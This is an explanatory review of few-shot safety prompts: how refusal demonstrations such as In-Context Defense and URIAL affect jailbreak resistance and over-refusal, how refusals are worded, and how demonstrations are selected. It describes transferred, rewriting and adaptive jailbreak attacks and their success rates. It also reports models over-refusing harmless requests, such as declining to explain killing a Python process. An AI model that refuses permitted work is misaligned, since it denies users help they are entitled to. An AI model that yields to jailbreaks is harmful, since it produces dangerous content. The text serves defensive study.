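# Choosing few-shot examples for safety prompts and testing whether they transfer across tasks

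## What few-shot safety prompts are and what they are meant to do

A few-shot safety prompt is a short set of worked examples that a developer places before a user's request to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Each example pairs a request with the response a well-behaved assistant would give, which is sometimes a refusal. The developer hopes the model will respond to the real request in the same way. "Few-shot" refers to the small number of examples, and a prompt with none is called "zero-shot". The method doesn't change the model itself, so it is easy to try.

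AI companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but examples in the prompt are still useful, partly because that training works unevenly. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave several small open models the 520 harmful instructions of AdvBench, a standard test collection, with no defense in the prompt and no tricks in the requests. Qwen-7B-Chat responded safely every time, but DeepSeek-7B-Chat did so only 54.8% of the time. Another reason to use examples is that a firm renting another company's model often cannot retrain it but can always write the prompt.

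### The parts of a prompt

Here is a complete prompt, invented for illustration and much shorter than most real ones.

| Part | Text | Response that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction | Help people with ordinary tasks. Decline anything that would harm someone, and say briefly why. | none |
| Refusal demonstration | How can I get into my neighbor's email? | I won't help with that, because it means reading private mail without permission. If you have lost access to your own account, I can explain how to recover it. |
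| Benign demonstration | How do I choose a good password for my email? | Pick a long phrase that you use nowhere else, and turn on two-step login. |
| New request | How can I read my partner's messages without their noticing? | left for the model to write |

The system instruction states the rule in general terms. The two demonstrations apply it to a harmful request and a harmless one. Both requests concern email accounts, so they differ in harmfulness but not in subject. Only the last row comes from the user. Wang and colleagues built their test prompts from the same parts, with either three refusal demonstrations or three benign ones after the instruction. One of their benign examples asks for the capital of France.

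A model given such a prompt does in-context learning, which means it picks up a task from examples in the input without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). If x stands for a request and y for a response, a prompt with k demonstrations has the form [x1, y1, ..., xk, yk, x], and the model supplies the missing y. In the table, k is 2. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds an optional instruction and describes the model as scoring every candidate answer against the instruction, the demonstrations and the new request together, then returning the highest-scoring one. Sorting reviews into positive and negative involves only two candidates, but the candidates for a safety prompt are all the replies a model could write, so it is much harder to tell whether a reply has followed the examples.

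Few-shot demonstrations usually come from the same task as the new request, but in safety prompts they often don't. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such prompt, the In-Context Defense. Its demonstrations show requests being refused, and those requests may be unrelated to what the user asks next.

### Protecting a product and running a benchmark

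Developers use these prompts to protect a deployed model, and researchers also use them to set the conditions of a safety test. For example, *V-DEAL* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, has a few-shot setting. It adds eight demonstrations, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to the system prompt and tells the model to follow the safety behavior they show. SciSafeEval, a benchmark of harmful scientific requests, also has a few-shot setting.

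The choice of examples matters in both cases, but for different reasons. A developer can use whichever set of refusals protects the product best, as long as they have checked it on a held-out set of requests that played no part in the choice. The danger is that the examples work on the requests the developer thought of but fail on those that users actually send.

A benchmark score describes a model together with its prompt, including any examples in it. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the prompts were the same or the difference between them is known to have little effect. The effect is often not small. On a classification task in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.907 with no demonstrations, 0.635 with two and about 0.78 with five or eight. (The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.) According to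 the paper, the demonstrations led the model to reason at length, so the right label appeared among irrelevant text. A reader who saw only the two-example score would badly misjudge the model. If a researcher tries several sets of examples and reports only the highest score, that score partly reflects how many sets they tried.

### Four measures

To score a safety prompt, researchers send the model harmful requests and, if they are careful, harmless ones too. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then sorts the responses. Four rates come out of this:

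- The safe rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that the judge considers safe.
- The attack success rate is one minus the safe rate. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get round a model's safety training.
- The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model explicitly declines.
- Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines.

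Suppose that two assistants each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with the following invented results.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused | 85 | 100 |
| Harmful requests: safe answer without a refusal | 7 | 0 |
| Harmful requests: unsafe answer | 8 | 0 |
| Harmless requests: helped | 95 | 0 |
| Harmless requests: refused | 5 | 100 |
| **Safe rate** | 92% | 100% |
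| **Attack success rate** | 8% | 0% |
| **Refusal rate** | 85% | 100% |
| **Over-refusal** | 5% | 100% |

Assistant B refuses everything. Its safe rate, attack success rate and refusal rate are all perfect, but nobody would want to use it. Only the bottom row shows the problem. A prompt that consists entirely of refusals pushes a model toward this behavior, and even an instruction without any examples can have some of the same effect. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a safety-minded system prompt raised over-refusal on 100 sensitive but harmless questions from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, and from 4.7% to 11.7% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. A company that tracked only its safe rate would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in over-refusal.

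The safe rate and the refusal rate can also differ because a response can be safe without being a refusal, as the seven safe answers in the second row suggest. For example, a model asked how to pick a neighbor's lock might recommend a locksmith. A response can also count as a refusal and still be unsafe. On AdvBench, Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Pangu-Embedded-7B, a Huawei model, refused 86.2% of requests but was safe on only 75.0%, so at least 11% of its responses must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. This could happen if a reply apologized and then supplied the material anyway, or if the judge, which was also a language model, made an error.

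Over-refusal figures need the same scrutiny. Wang and colleagues report that the ordinary version of the Pangu model refused 78.0% of requests from XSTest, a test set for over-refusal, but they had first wrapped the requests in jailbreak text. Refusing a request wrapped this way is not clearly a mistake, so the figure provides little evidence of how the model treats ordinary users.

### Why examples change what a model does

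It is not obvious why two or three examples should alter a model's behavior at all when its weights stay fixed. One account treats the examples as clues. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the observation that documents hang together. A biography goes on being a biography, so a model that predicts the next word well has to infer what sort of text it is continuing. They call this hidden property a concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the model infers that names are being followed by nationalities, and "Polish" becomes the likeliest word. For a finite list of concepts the rule is

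p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

which is to say that the model averages over the concepts and gives most weight to those that fit the prompt best. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept wins as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries enough information about it to outweigh the oddity of the format (ordinary text seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi"). The proof assumes a simple statistical model of the training text and a language model that has learned it perfectly, and their experiments used a small artificial dataset. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to large models in practical settings.

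In a safety prompt, the hidden concept would be something like a persona. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three personas start out equally likely: an assistant that helps with everything, one that refuses only harmful requests, and one that refuses everything. The first would produce the refusal demonstration with probability 0.1, and the other two with probability 0.8. After that demonstration, their probabilities are about 6%, 47% and 47%, so the first persona is unlikely but the other two are still equally likely. Adding a benign demonstration separates those two. If the first two personas would produce it with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.1, the probabilities become roughly 10%, 81% and 9%.

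There is some direct evidence for personas, though it varies by model. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed harmless, helpful exchanges with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, prompts with more harmless exchanges led to less compliance with a final harmful request, even though those exchanges had nothing to do with safety. Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless exchanges strengthen the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. But OLMo-3.1-32B showed no significant effect, and GPT-OSS-20B showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

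The rival account holds that examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which answers are available and how to set them out, while the ability to do the task comes from training. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, across 12 combinations of model and scoring method and up to 26 datasets. If the model were learning the task from the examples, wrong labels should have done much more damage. Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups they tried. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Breaking up the format that pairs each input with a label made the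 models perform about as badly as they did with no demonstrations, or worse. If this account is right, a refusal demonstration would work largely by showing the model that refusal is an available answer.

Later work has shown that the labels matter more than this. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that averages over many datasets had hidden large effects. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by up to 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. The effect also depends on model size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues swapped every label for its opposite, and the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below chance, which means it was following the swapped labels. Small models mostly ignored the swapped labels, and instruction tuning, the training that makes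 a raw model follow directions, made models less likely to follow them. Swapped labels can still hurt small models, however. In Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight swapped ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) concludes that models do use the labels and can even learn new tasks from them, but never fully lose the associations they acquired in training.

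In the newest of these experiments, reported in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed only the labels on the example texts, and the predictions of open models moved toward the new labels. Written definitions in the same prompt weakened this effect but did not remove it. The task was to classify political texts, but if the result also holds for refusals, a sound system instruction will not fully cancel out a bad demonstration.

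*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a result that should worry anyone who fills a prompt with refusals. When all eight demonstrations carried the same label, accuracy on items that called for the other label fell to 12% or less in six small models. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and under 0.2% on the right answer. Liu concludes that a model treats the answers it has seen as the only ones permitted, and that the hidden-concept account cannot explain this. The second conclusion seems premature, since "reply with one of these words" is itself a concept that a model might infer. Liu also did not test refusals. The experiments used raw models giving one-word answers, and in one instruction-tuned model the usual chat format shrank the effect considerably.

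Both accounts are probably partly right, to degrees that differ between models. Dai and Patel found that Llama-3.1-8B copied the demonstrated opening "Answer:" in 86.9% of its refusals, so it took the format from the examples while rejecting their content. Gemma-4-31B dropped the format almost entirely when it refused.

On either account, examples should help most where training has not already taught the model the intended behavior. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) fits this: four examples typically improved text classification by 1 to 3% for GPT-5.2, and often by more than 10% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Stronger models still gain on unfamiliar tasks. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy on an artificial puzzle about paths through a graph once it had 32 examples. Neither test involved refusals, but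 they suggest that a model with thorough safety training has less to gain from a few more example refusals in everyday English than from examples in a kind of text that its training covered less well.

The two accounts also lead to different predictions about what happens when the examples or the task change. If a few refusals establish a cautious persona, then a different set of refusals should work nearly as well, and the caution should extend to very different requests. If the examples mainly supply a format and a set of possible answers, the benefit may depend on the particular examples and fade when requests no longer resemble them, such as when the input is a molecule written as a line of symbols rather than a question in plain English. Testing a few-shot safety prompt therefore means checking whether any good result holds with different examples and on different tasks.

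## Writing demonstrations of refusal

Benchmarks such as AdvBench contain hundreds of harmful requests that can be used in refusal demonstrations, but the reply takes more thought. It can include an apology, a statement that the assistant won't help, an explanation, a better alternative, or several of these. Wang and colleagues give a sample refusal that begins "I can't help with that" and then explains in one sentence that hacking into an account is illegal and violates its owner's privacy. Other researchers have written refusals that open with sympathy and close with advice. Experiments from 2024 and 2026 suggest that these differences substantially affect both safety and over-refusal.

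### In-Context Defense

The simplest recipe is In-Context Defense, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. It has three steps:

1. Collect a few harmful requests, for example from a benchmark.
2. Send each one, with no jailbreak around it, to a model that already refuses such things, and keep the refusals.
3. Put the resulting pairs in front of every user's request, as if they were earlier turns of the conversation.

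Wei and colleagues used only one or two pairs of requests and refusals, and offer a theorem on why so few should be enough. They drew the requests at random from AdvBench and had Vicuna, an open chat model of the time, write the refusals. In their sample refusal, the assistant apologizes, says it cannot provide a weapon-making tutorial, and mentions the illegality and danger, but offers no alternative.

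The recipe added at most 2% to the models' response time. The pairs go into the conversation, so a company can use them even where it cannot edit the system instruction.

Wei and colleagues tested the defense on four models from 2023 against two kinds of jailbreak. In a transferred attack, the attacker develops a string of text using other models, then attaches it to the request. In a rewriting attack, a second language model repeatedly rephrases the request based on the replies it gets. The table gives attack success rates. Its "safety reminder" rows are for a rival defense that adds an instruction to the system message but no examples.

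| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred | None | 60% | 21% | 35% | 1% |
| Transferred | Safety reminder | 39% | 14% | 32% | 0% |
| Transferred | One refusal | 12% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Transferred | Two refusals | 4% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Rewriting | None | 59% | 26% | 43% | 20% |
| Rewriting | Safety reminder | 50% | 25% | 34% | 16% |
| Rewriting | One refusal | 51% | 16% | 14% | 8% |
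| Rewriting | Two refusals | 48% | 2% | 12% | 2% |

Two refusal demonstrations worked better than the reminder wherever there was room to improve, but how much they helped depended on both the model and the attack. Vicuna became almost immune to the transferred attack but stayed nearly as vulnerable as before to the rewriting attack. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. Testing only one model against one attack could therefore have made the method look either very effective or barely effective.

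Wei and colleagues also let attackers tune the attack text against the model with the refusal demonstrations in place, which is the fairest test of a defense that attackers may know about. With two demonstrations, the average attack success rate over the three open models fell from 65% to 40% for one such attack and from 67% to 44% for another. On Vicuna alone, the attacks still succeeded 75% and 81% of the time. In-Context Defense therefore makes these attacks less reliable but doesn't stop a determined attacker.

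### How far to trust the result

Several features of the test bear on how much these numbers prove. To their credit, Wei and colleagues drew the demonstrations three times and averaged the results, so the scores do not rest on one lucky or carefully chosen pair. But the demonstrations and the test requests came from the same benchmark. Requests in one collection tend to resemble each other in phrasing and subject, which makes the model's task easier than it would be with real users. (This is one of several ways in which a few-shot safety score can come out too high.)

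The scoring also relied partly on a program that searched each response for about thirty phrases and counted a match as a refusal. The list includes "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", but also "illegal", "never" and even "Hello!". The program would therefore count a response as a refusal if it warned that something was illegal and then explained how to do it. Demonstrations could make this error more common, since the sample refusal contains several of the listed phrases and Dai and Patel found that some models copy the format of their examples but not the content. Wei and colleagues knew that phrase matching is unreliable, so they had a second model judge whether each response was harmful and settled disagreements by hand, which should have caught most of the errors.

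The weakest claim is that the defense does no harm to ordinary use. Wei and colleagues checked this on GLUE, a set of standard language tasks, and MT-Bench, which rates conversational replies out of 10. With two refusals in the prompt, Vicuna's GLUE average fell from 70.3 to 69.8 and GPT-4's rose from 88.1 to 89.4. The MT-Bench scores moved just as little. But both benchmarks test general ability, so they are weak evidence about over-refusal, which starts with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

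In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested In-Context Defense and ten other defenses on six small open models, using the harmful and harmless requests in XSTest, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The harmful requests came without jailbreaks, and In-Context Defense barely reduced the average share of them that the models accepted, from 18.5% to 18.1%. The rate fell from 18.1% to 13.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 31.5% to 26.0% for Phi-3.5-mini, but rose from 28.0% to 35.0% for Mistral-7B.

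Outright refusals of XSTest's harmless requests changed only slightly, rising from 0.4% to 2.4% for Mistral-7B and from 0.8% to 3.6% for Phi-3.5-mini, and falling from 8.0% to 6.4% for Qwen2-7B. But Phi-3.5-mini's partial refusals more than doubled. With the demonstrations, Mistral-7B did worse on both kinds of request, accepting more harmful ones and refusing more harmless ones.

On the general tests, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on health questions unexpectedly dropped from 53% to 36%, although its scores in law, arithmetic and instruction-following hardly changed. Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B showed no such drop. The drop would matter to a developer of a medical assistant, but tests on GLUE and MT-Bench would probably not have revealed it.

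The two studies are compatible because Wei and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks, while Zhang and colleagues measured responses to plain requests near the borderline. Together they suggest that one or two example refusals help a model keep refusing, under a jailbreak, what it would already refuse if asked plainly, but do much less to improve its judgment about which requests to refuse.

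### URIAL: three examples for an untuned model

In-Context Defense starts with models that companies have already trained to refuse. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents URIAL, a method that relies more on its examples because it works on untuned models. These models have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants, so they may respond to a question by repeating it or producing more questions.

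The idea came from comparing untuned models with their assistant versions. Lin and colleagues had the chat version of Llama-2-7B write responses, and at each token (a word or part of a word) they checked how the untuned version ranked the same token. Across 1,000 examples, the chat model's token was the untuned model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two versions differed mostly near the start of responses and on words that set the tone, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". If training mainly changes a model's manner, a few examples written in the right manner might have much of the same effect.

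A URIAL prompt begins with a system instruction to be helpful, honest and safe, which adds that the assistant may decline controversial topics. Three fixed examples follow:

- a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money;
- a user playing a detective asks how to get a confession without violating the suspect's rights;
- a user asks about types of renewable energy.

Only the first example demonstrates refusal. The second is useful alongside it because it shows the assistant helping with a sensitive but legitimate request.

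Lin and colleagues restyled the answers by hand to resemble ChatGPT's, with a friendly opening, numbered points where they suit the question, and a closing remark. Their refusal contains an expression of sympathy, the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request", a recommendation to talk to someone trusted or report the theft, and a final reminder that violence is not a solution. They chose this over a bare "Sorry, I cannot answer this." The whole prompt is about 1,000 tokens long and never changes, so a computer can process it once and reuse the result.

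To measure safety, Lin and colleagues sent the models 200 hostile requests and had ChatGPT score the responses from 1 to 5. Untuned Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with no examples, 1.97 with ordinary examples in their original style, and 4.29 with URIAL. Adding five more examples, one of them about safety, raised its score to 4.97, close to the chat version's 5.00. Untuned Mistral-7B scored 4.92 with URIAL, higher than the 4.75 of its instruction-tuned version.

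One result suggests that the refusal demonstration does not explain all of this. The much larger Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 with the renewable-energy example alone, so the system instruction and a polite sample answer were nearly enough without any refusal in the prompt.

In small models, by contrast, the examples can matter more than the instruction. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested parts of the URIAL prompt separately and together on 100 safety requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without URIAL's Markdown formatting, untuned Llama-2-7B scored 2.12 with neither instruction nor examples, 2.92 with the instruction alone, 4.17 with the three examples alone and the top score of 5.00 with both.

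### What one sentence is worth

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the wording of the example answers matters. They kept URIAL's three requests and its system instruction but replaced the answers with ones from GPT-4. GPT-4's reply to the request about torturing a friend is sensible but contains no refusal. It offers sympathy, points out that retaliation tends to make conflicts worse, and recommends a calm conversation or a mediator.

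In the last row of the table, Huang and colleagues inserted one sentence from URIAL's refusal into GPT-4's reply: "However, I cannot assist with that request."

| Answers in the examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4's | 3.50 | 3.84 | 4.92 |
| GPT-4's, with the added sentence | 3.88 | 4.36 | 4.93 |

GPT-4's answers lowered the safety scores of the 7B and 13B models by more than a point. The added sentence recovered about a quarter of that loss at 7B and nearly half at 13B. The number of responses with the worst possible score fell from 32 to 23 out of 100 in the 7B model and from 21 to 11 in the 13B model. The added sentence was hardly necessary for the 70B model.

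The last two rows are the cleaner comparison because they differ by one sentence. The first two rows differ in all three answers, including the harmless ones, so the gap between them can't be attributed entirely to the wording of the refusal. GPT-4's answers are also longer, and they made the smaller models write longer responses.

Huang and colleagues suspect that an explicit refusal in the example makes it easier for the model to refuse. This is plausible, because a person can tell that GPT-4's reply declines the request, but the reply is worded like any other advice. A small model that imitates the wording will keep giving advice, which may be harmful when the request is different.

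### Statement and rationale

The safety scores so far seem to favor explicit refusals, but they came only from hostile requests and could not show whether the added sentence also made the models refuse harmless ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that explicit statements of refusal do make models refuse harmless requests.

Kim and Kim divide a refusal into a statement that declines the request and a rationale that explains what is wrong with it. If a user asks how to get into a neighbor's email, the statement might be "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the rationale might be "Reading someone's mail without permission violates their privacy and is often illegal." A response with only the rationale still withholds what the user asked for, but it doesn't explicitly decline.

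Most of the study concerns fine-tuning, but one experiment used prompts. Kim and Kim took the URIAL prompt, kept its two helpful examples, and increased the number of refusal examples from one to three. They wrote these refusals in three versions, with only a refusal statement, only a rationale, or both. They tested three untuned models on harmful requests from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and on harmless but alarming ones from XSTest and OKTest. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, counted evasive or partial answers to harmless requests as refusals, so the over-refusal figures are higher than they would be under a lenient standard.

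| Model | Refusals in the prompt | Complied with harmful requests (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) | Over-refusal (XSTest / OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement only | 6% / 1% | 42% / 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rationale only | 6% / 6% | 19% / 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 4% / 3% | 48% / 35% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Statement only | 0% / 1% | 48% / 47% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Rationale only | 0% / 4% | 28% / 32% |
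| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Both | 0% / 4% | 51% / 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statement only | 0% / 1% | 42% / 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Rationale only | 2% / 7% | 19% / 29% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Both | 1% / 3% | 37% / 42% |

Removing the statement from a full refusal, leaving only the rationale, cut over-refusal by 13 to 29 percentage points in every model and on both test sets. One test question was how to kill a Python process, which means closing a program. The model declined to answer with either kind of prompt that contained statements, but explained the command when the prompt contained only rationales.

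Kim and Kim conclude that rationales alone preserve safety, which is a fair reading of the AdvBench results. On MaliciousInstruct, however, compliance was 1% in all three models with statements alone and 4 to 7% with rationales alone. The set has only about a hundred requests, so the difference is a few responses per model, but it appears in all three. The developer of a homework helper might gladly accept this increase in compliance in exchange for far fewer pointless refusals, but the developer of a laboratory assistant might not.

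The experiment also doesn't fully separate the parts of a refusal. One of the three rationales, written for a user who wants revenge on a bully, also advises talking to a teacher or counselor, so some of the benefit may come from the suggested alternative rather than the reason for refusing. The rationales are also longer than the statements. Kim and Kim controlled for length only in the fine-tuning experiments, where the benefit remained after they cut each rationale to its first sentence.

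Differences in the text that remains without a refusal statement may partly explain how this fits with the finding that an explicit "I cannot assist" makes small models safer. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's reply is mild and mostly consists of advice. Kim and Kim's rationale for the same request calls it harmful, illegal and a form of violence. A plain refusal or a plain condemnation would mark the request as one the assistant does not fulfill, and GPT-4's text contains neither. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differ in their models, scoring and number of refusals in the prompt. It would be easy to test by adding a blunt reason, instead of a blunt refusal, to GPT-4's reply.

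### Choices for the writer

The first choice is how explicitly to refuse. An explicit statement of refusal is safer for a small or untuned model, but it carries a real risk of over-refusal. Changing the statement's position or wording may reduce that risk. When Kim and Kim fine-tuned models on 256 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B helped with 39% of XSTest's harmless requests if the statement came first and 60% if it came last. Keeping it first but wording it in fifteen different ways gave 55%. With no statement the figure was 71%, but it fell to 44% when every rationale opened with "Thank you for asking!", a phrase that does not express refusal. Over-refusal therefore seems to come partly from any fixed opening that a model can learn to associate with refusing. Kim and Kim did not test these variations in a prompt, where the effects may differ from those in training. Still, there is little downside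 to varying the openings of the refusals or putting the reason before the statement.

If the refusal gives a reason, the reason can be general ("this kind of behavior is illegal") or specific to the request ("counterfeiting money is illegal"). Specific reasons did better in the fine-tuning experiments, raising helpfulness on XSTest's harmless requests from 66% to 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 69% to 83% for Mistral-7B. As before, less over-refusal came with slightly less safety, as compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 5% for Llama and from 3% to 8% for Mistral.

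It is harder to tell whether a refusal should offer an alternative, because none of these experiments varied the alternative alone. URIAL's refusal includes one and In-Context Defense's sample does not, and both prompts improved safety. GPT-4's reply consists largely of alternatives and did worst, so offering alternatives evidently can't replace declining. The best argument for including one is that it helps the user, who may have made a bad request because of a legitimate problem.

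Researchers have studied the topic of the harmful request the least. Huang and colleagues used URIAL's requests throughout and list this as a limitation. Lin and colleagues replaced all three of their examples, and Mistral-7B's safety score only moved from 4.92 to 4.93, but scores so close to the maximum leave little room to show a difference. Wei and colleagues drew three random sets and reported only the average.

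The best clue again comes from fine-tuning. Kim and Kim trained models on refusals across many topics, but included the statement only when the request contained a chosen word. When that word was "steal", Mistral-7B's helpfulness on harmless questions containing "steal" fell from 68% to 40%. When it was a different word, helpfulness on the same questions fell only to between 50% and 62%. If prompts work the same way, a refusal about drugs could make a pharmacy's assistant reluctant to answer ordinary questions about medicines. One precaution is to follow such a refusal with a benign demonstration that uses the same vocabulary, much as URIAL includes a detective's legitimate question about a subject that sounds improper.

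## Choosing demonstrations from a pool

A developer who has collected a few hundred checked exchanges, some of them refusals, has to decide which three or four to put in the prompt. They can use one fixed set for every user or have a program look up a new set for each request. A fixed set costs less to run and is easier to test because the prompt never changes. A retrieved set can resemble the request it accompanies, but in some experiments that resemblance made the answers worse.

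### Five methods in order of cost

| Method | Steps | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picking | Write or pick a few examples by judgment | An author who knows the task | The examples cover only the requests the author thought of |
| Random draw | Draw a few examples by chance, either once or anew each time | A pool of checked examples | An unlucky draw, such as three refusals and no helpful answer |
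| Nearest neighbors | Measure how similar each example is to the request and take the closest | A pool large enough to hold close matches, and a model that measures similarity | Near-duplicates, or neighbors that share the request's subject but need a different response |
| Similarity balanced against diversity | Take the closest example, then add others that are close to the request but unlike those already in the set | The same, plus a weight for diversity | Examples with little bearing on the request |
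| Search by measured performance | Try many sets on practice questions and keep the best | Practice questions with known answers or a judge, and hundreds or thousands of model calls | A set that suits the practice questions but not new ones |

URIAL uses hand-picked examples. Hand-picking takes little effort, but only further tests can show whether other examples would have done better. Random draws avoid the author's blind spots, but results can vary widely between draws. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection*, cite an earlier study in which the best and worst random draws differed by more than 30% on four classification tasks.

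Nearest-neighbor methods usually rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Each lookup is quick but must run for every request.

Only the last method checks whether the examples actually work, and its final score has to come from a held-out set.

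### Why the closest examples can make a poor set

Suppose a user writes, "I've lost the key to my shed. How do I get the lock open?" The pool contains three candidate demonstrations, with similarity scores invented for this example.

| Candidate | Response in the pool | Similarity to the request | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. How do I get the lock on my neighbor's shed open? | Refusal | 0.82 | – |
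| B. How can I open the lock on a neighbor's shed? | Refusal | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| C. How do I replace a worn padlock? | Helpful answer | 0.55 | 0.30 |

If the prompt has room for two examples, plain similarity takes A and B, although B adds almost nothing to A. A common remedy is maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, which scores each remaining candidate as

λ × (similarity to the request) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to any example already in the set).

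The weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 counts relevance and redundancy equally. A still comes first because there are no earlier picks for it to duplicate. For the second place, B scores 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.075 and C scores 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.125, so the method picks C. It would pick B only if λ were above about 0.72.

The choice matters more here than in a math prompt. The user's request is harmless, but plain similarity selects two refusals to precede it, while the balanced rule selects one refusal and one helpful answer. The balanced rule produced this mix by luck, because the formula compares only requests, not responses. If C had been a harmful question about padlocks, the balanced set would also have been two refusals. A developer who wants both kinds of response can guarantee it by looking up the closest refusal and the closest benign demonstration separately.

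### Evidence from tests of accuracy

Most research on selecting demonstrations concerns questions with right answers, not refusal. It still helps us judge whether the selection methods that take little compute work as expected.

*Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit et al., 2025) compares several methods with its own search method, CASE. It tests them on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with five examples in the prompt, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

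| Selection method | School math | Algebra | Math with tables | Financial reports | Yes/no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.8 | 49.8 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 81.0 |
| Hand-picked | 73.5 | 44.9 | 71.2 | 52.2 | 73.1 |
| Nearest neighbors | 53.1 | 52.8 | 78.0 | 52.7 | 81.8 |
| MMR, equal weights | 54.4 | 51.2 | 77.3 | 49.9 | 82.9 |
| CASE | 79.9 | 54.7 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 84.5 |

None of the simple methods was reliable. Hand-picked examples did worse than random ones on three of the five datasets. Nearest neighbors beat random examples by 22 points on math with tables but trailed them by almost 15 points on school math, where GPT-3.5 did better with no examples (67.0%). Balancing similarity against diversity hardly changed the results.

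CASE did best on all five. It treats each possible set of five examples as one option and tries to find the best options with few tests:

1. Sort the pool into five clusters of similar questions, and form sets by taking one example from each cluster.
2. Keep a list of the ten sets that look best and a shorter list of five challengers, which random new sets can join if they look promising.
3. Pick the set whose test would best separate the leaders from the challengers, and have the model answer 20 practice questions with it.
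4. Update the predicted scores of all sets, and repeat until no challenger seems likely to beat the leaders by more than a small margin.

The program predicts a set's score by summing αᵢsᵢ over its five examples, where sᵢ is example i's average similarity to the practice questions and αᵢ is a weight learned from the tests. One test can therefore inform the predictions for thousands of sets that share an example. Because the formula only adds, it cannot account for two examples duplicating each other, although taking one from each cluster probably prevents the worst cases. On school math, CASE needed 480 model calls, against 3,619 for EXPLORA, an earlier search method from the same group.

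Purohit and colleagues combined the search and the lookup. They used CASE to find ten good sets, then picked the set closest to each new question and took a majority vote over several answers. This scored 87.5% on school math, compared with 80.2% for ordinary nearest neighbors with the same voting. On the other datasets, the gain ranged from about 1.6 to 9.8 points.

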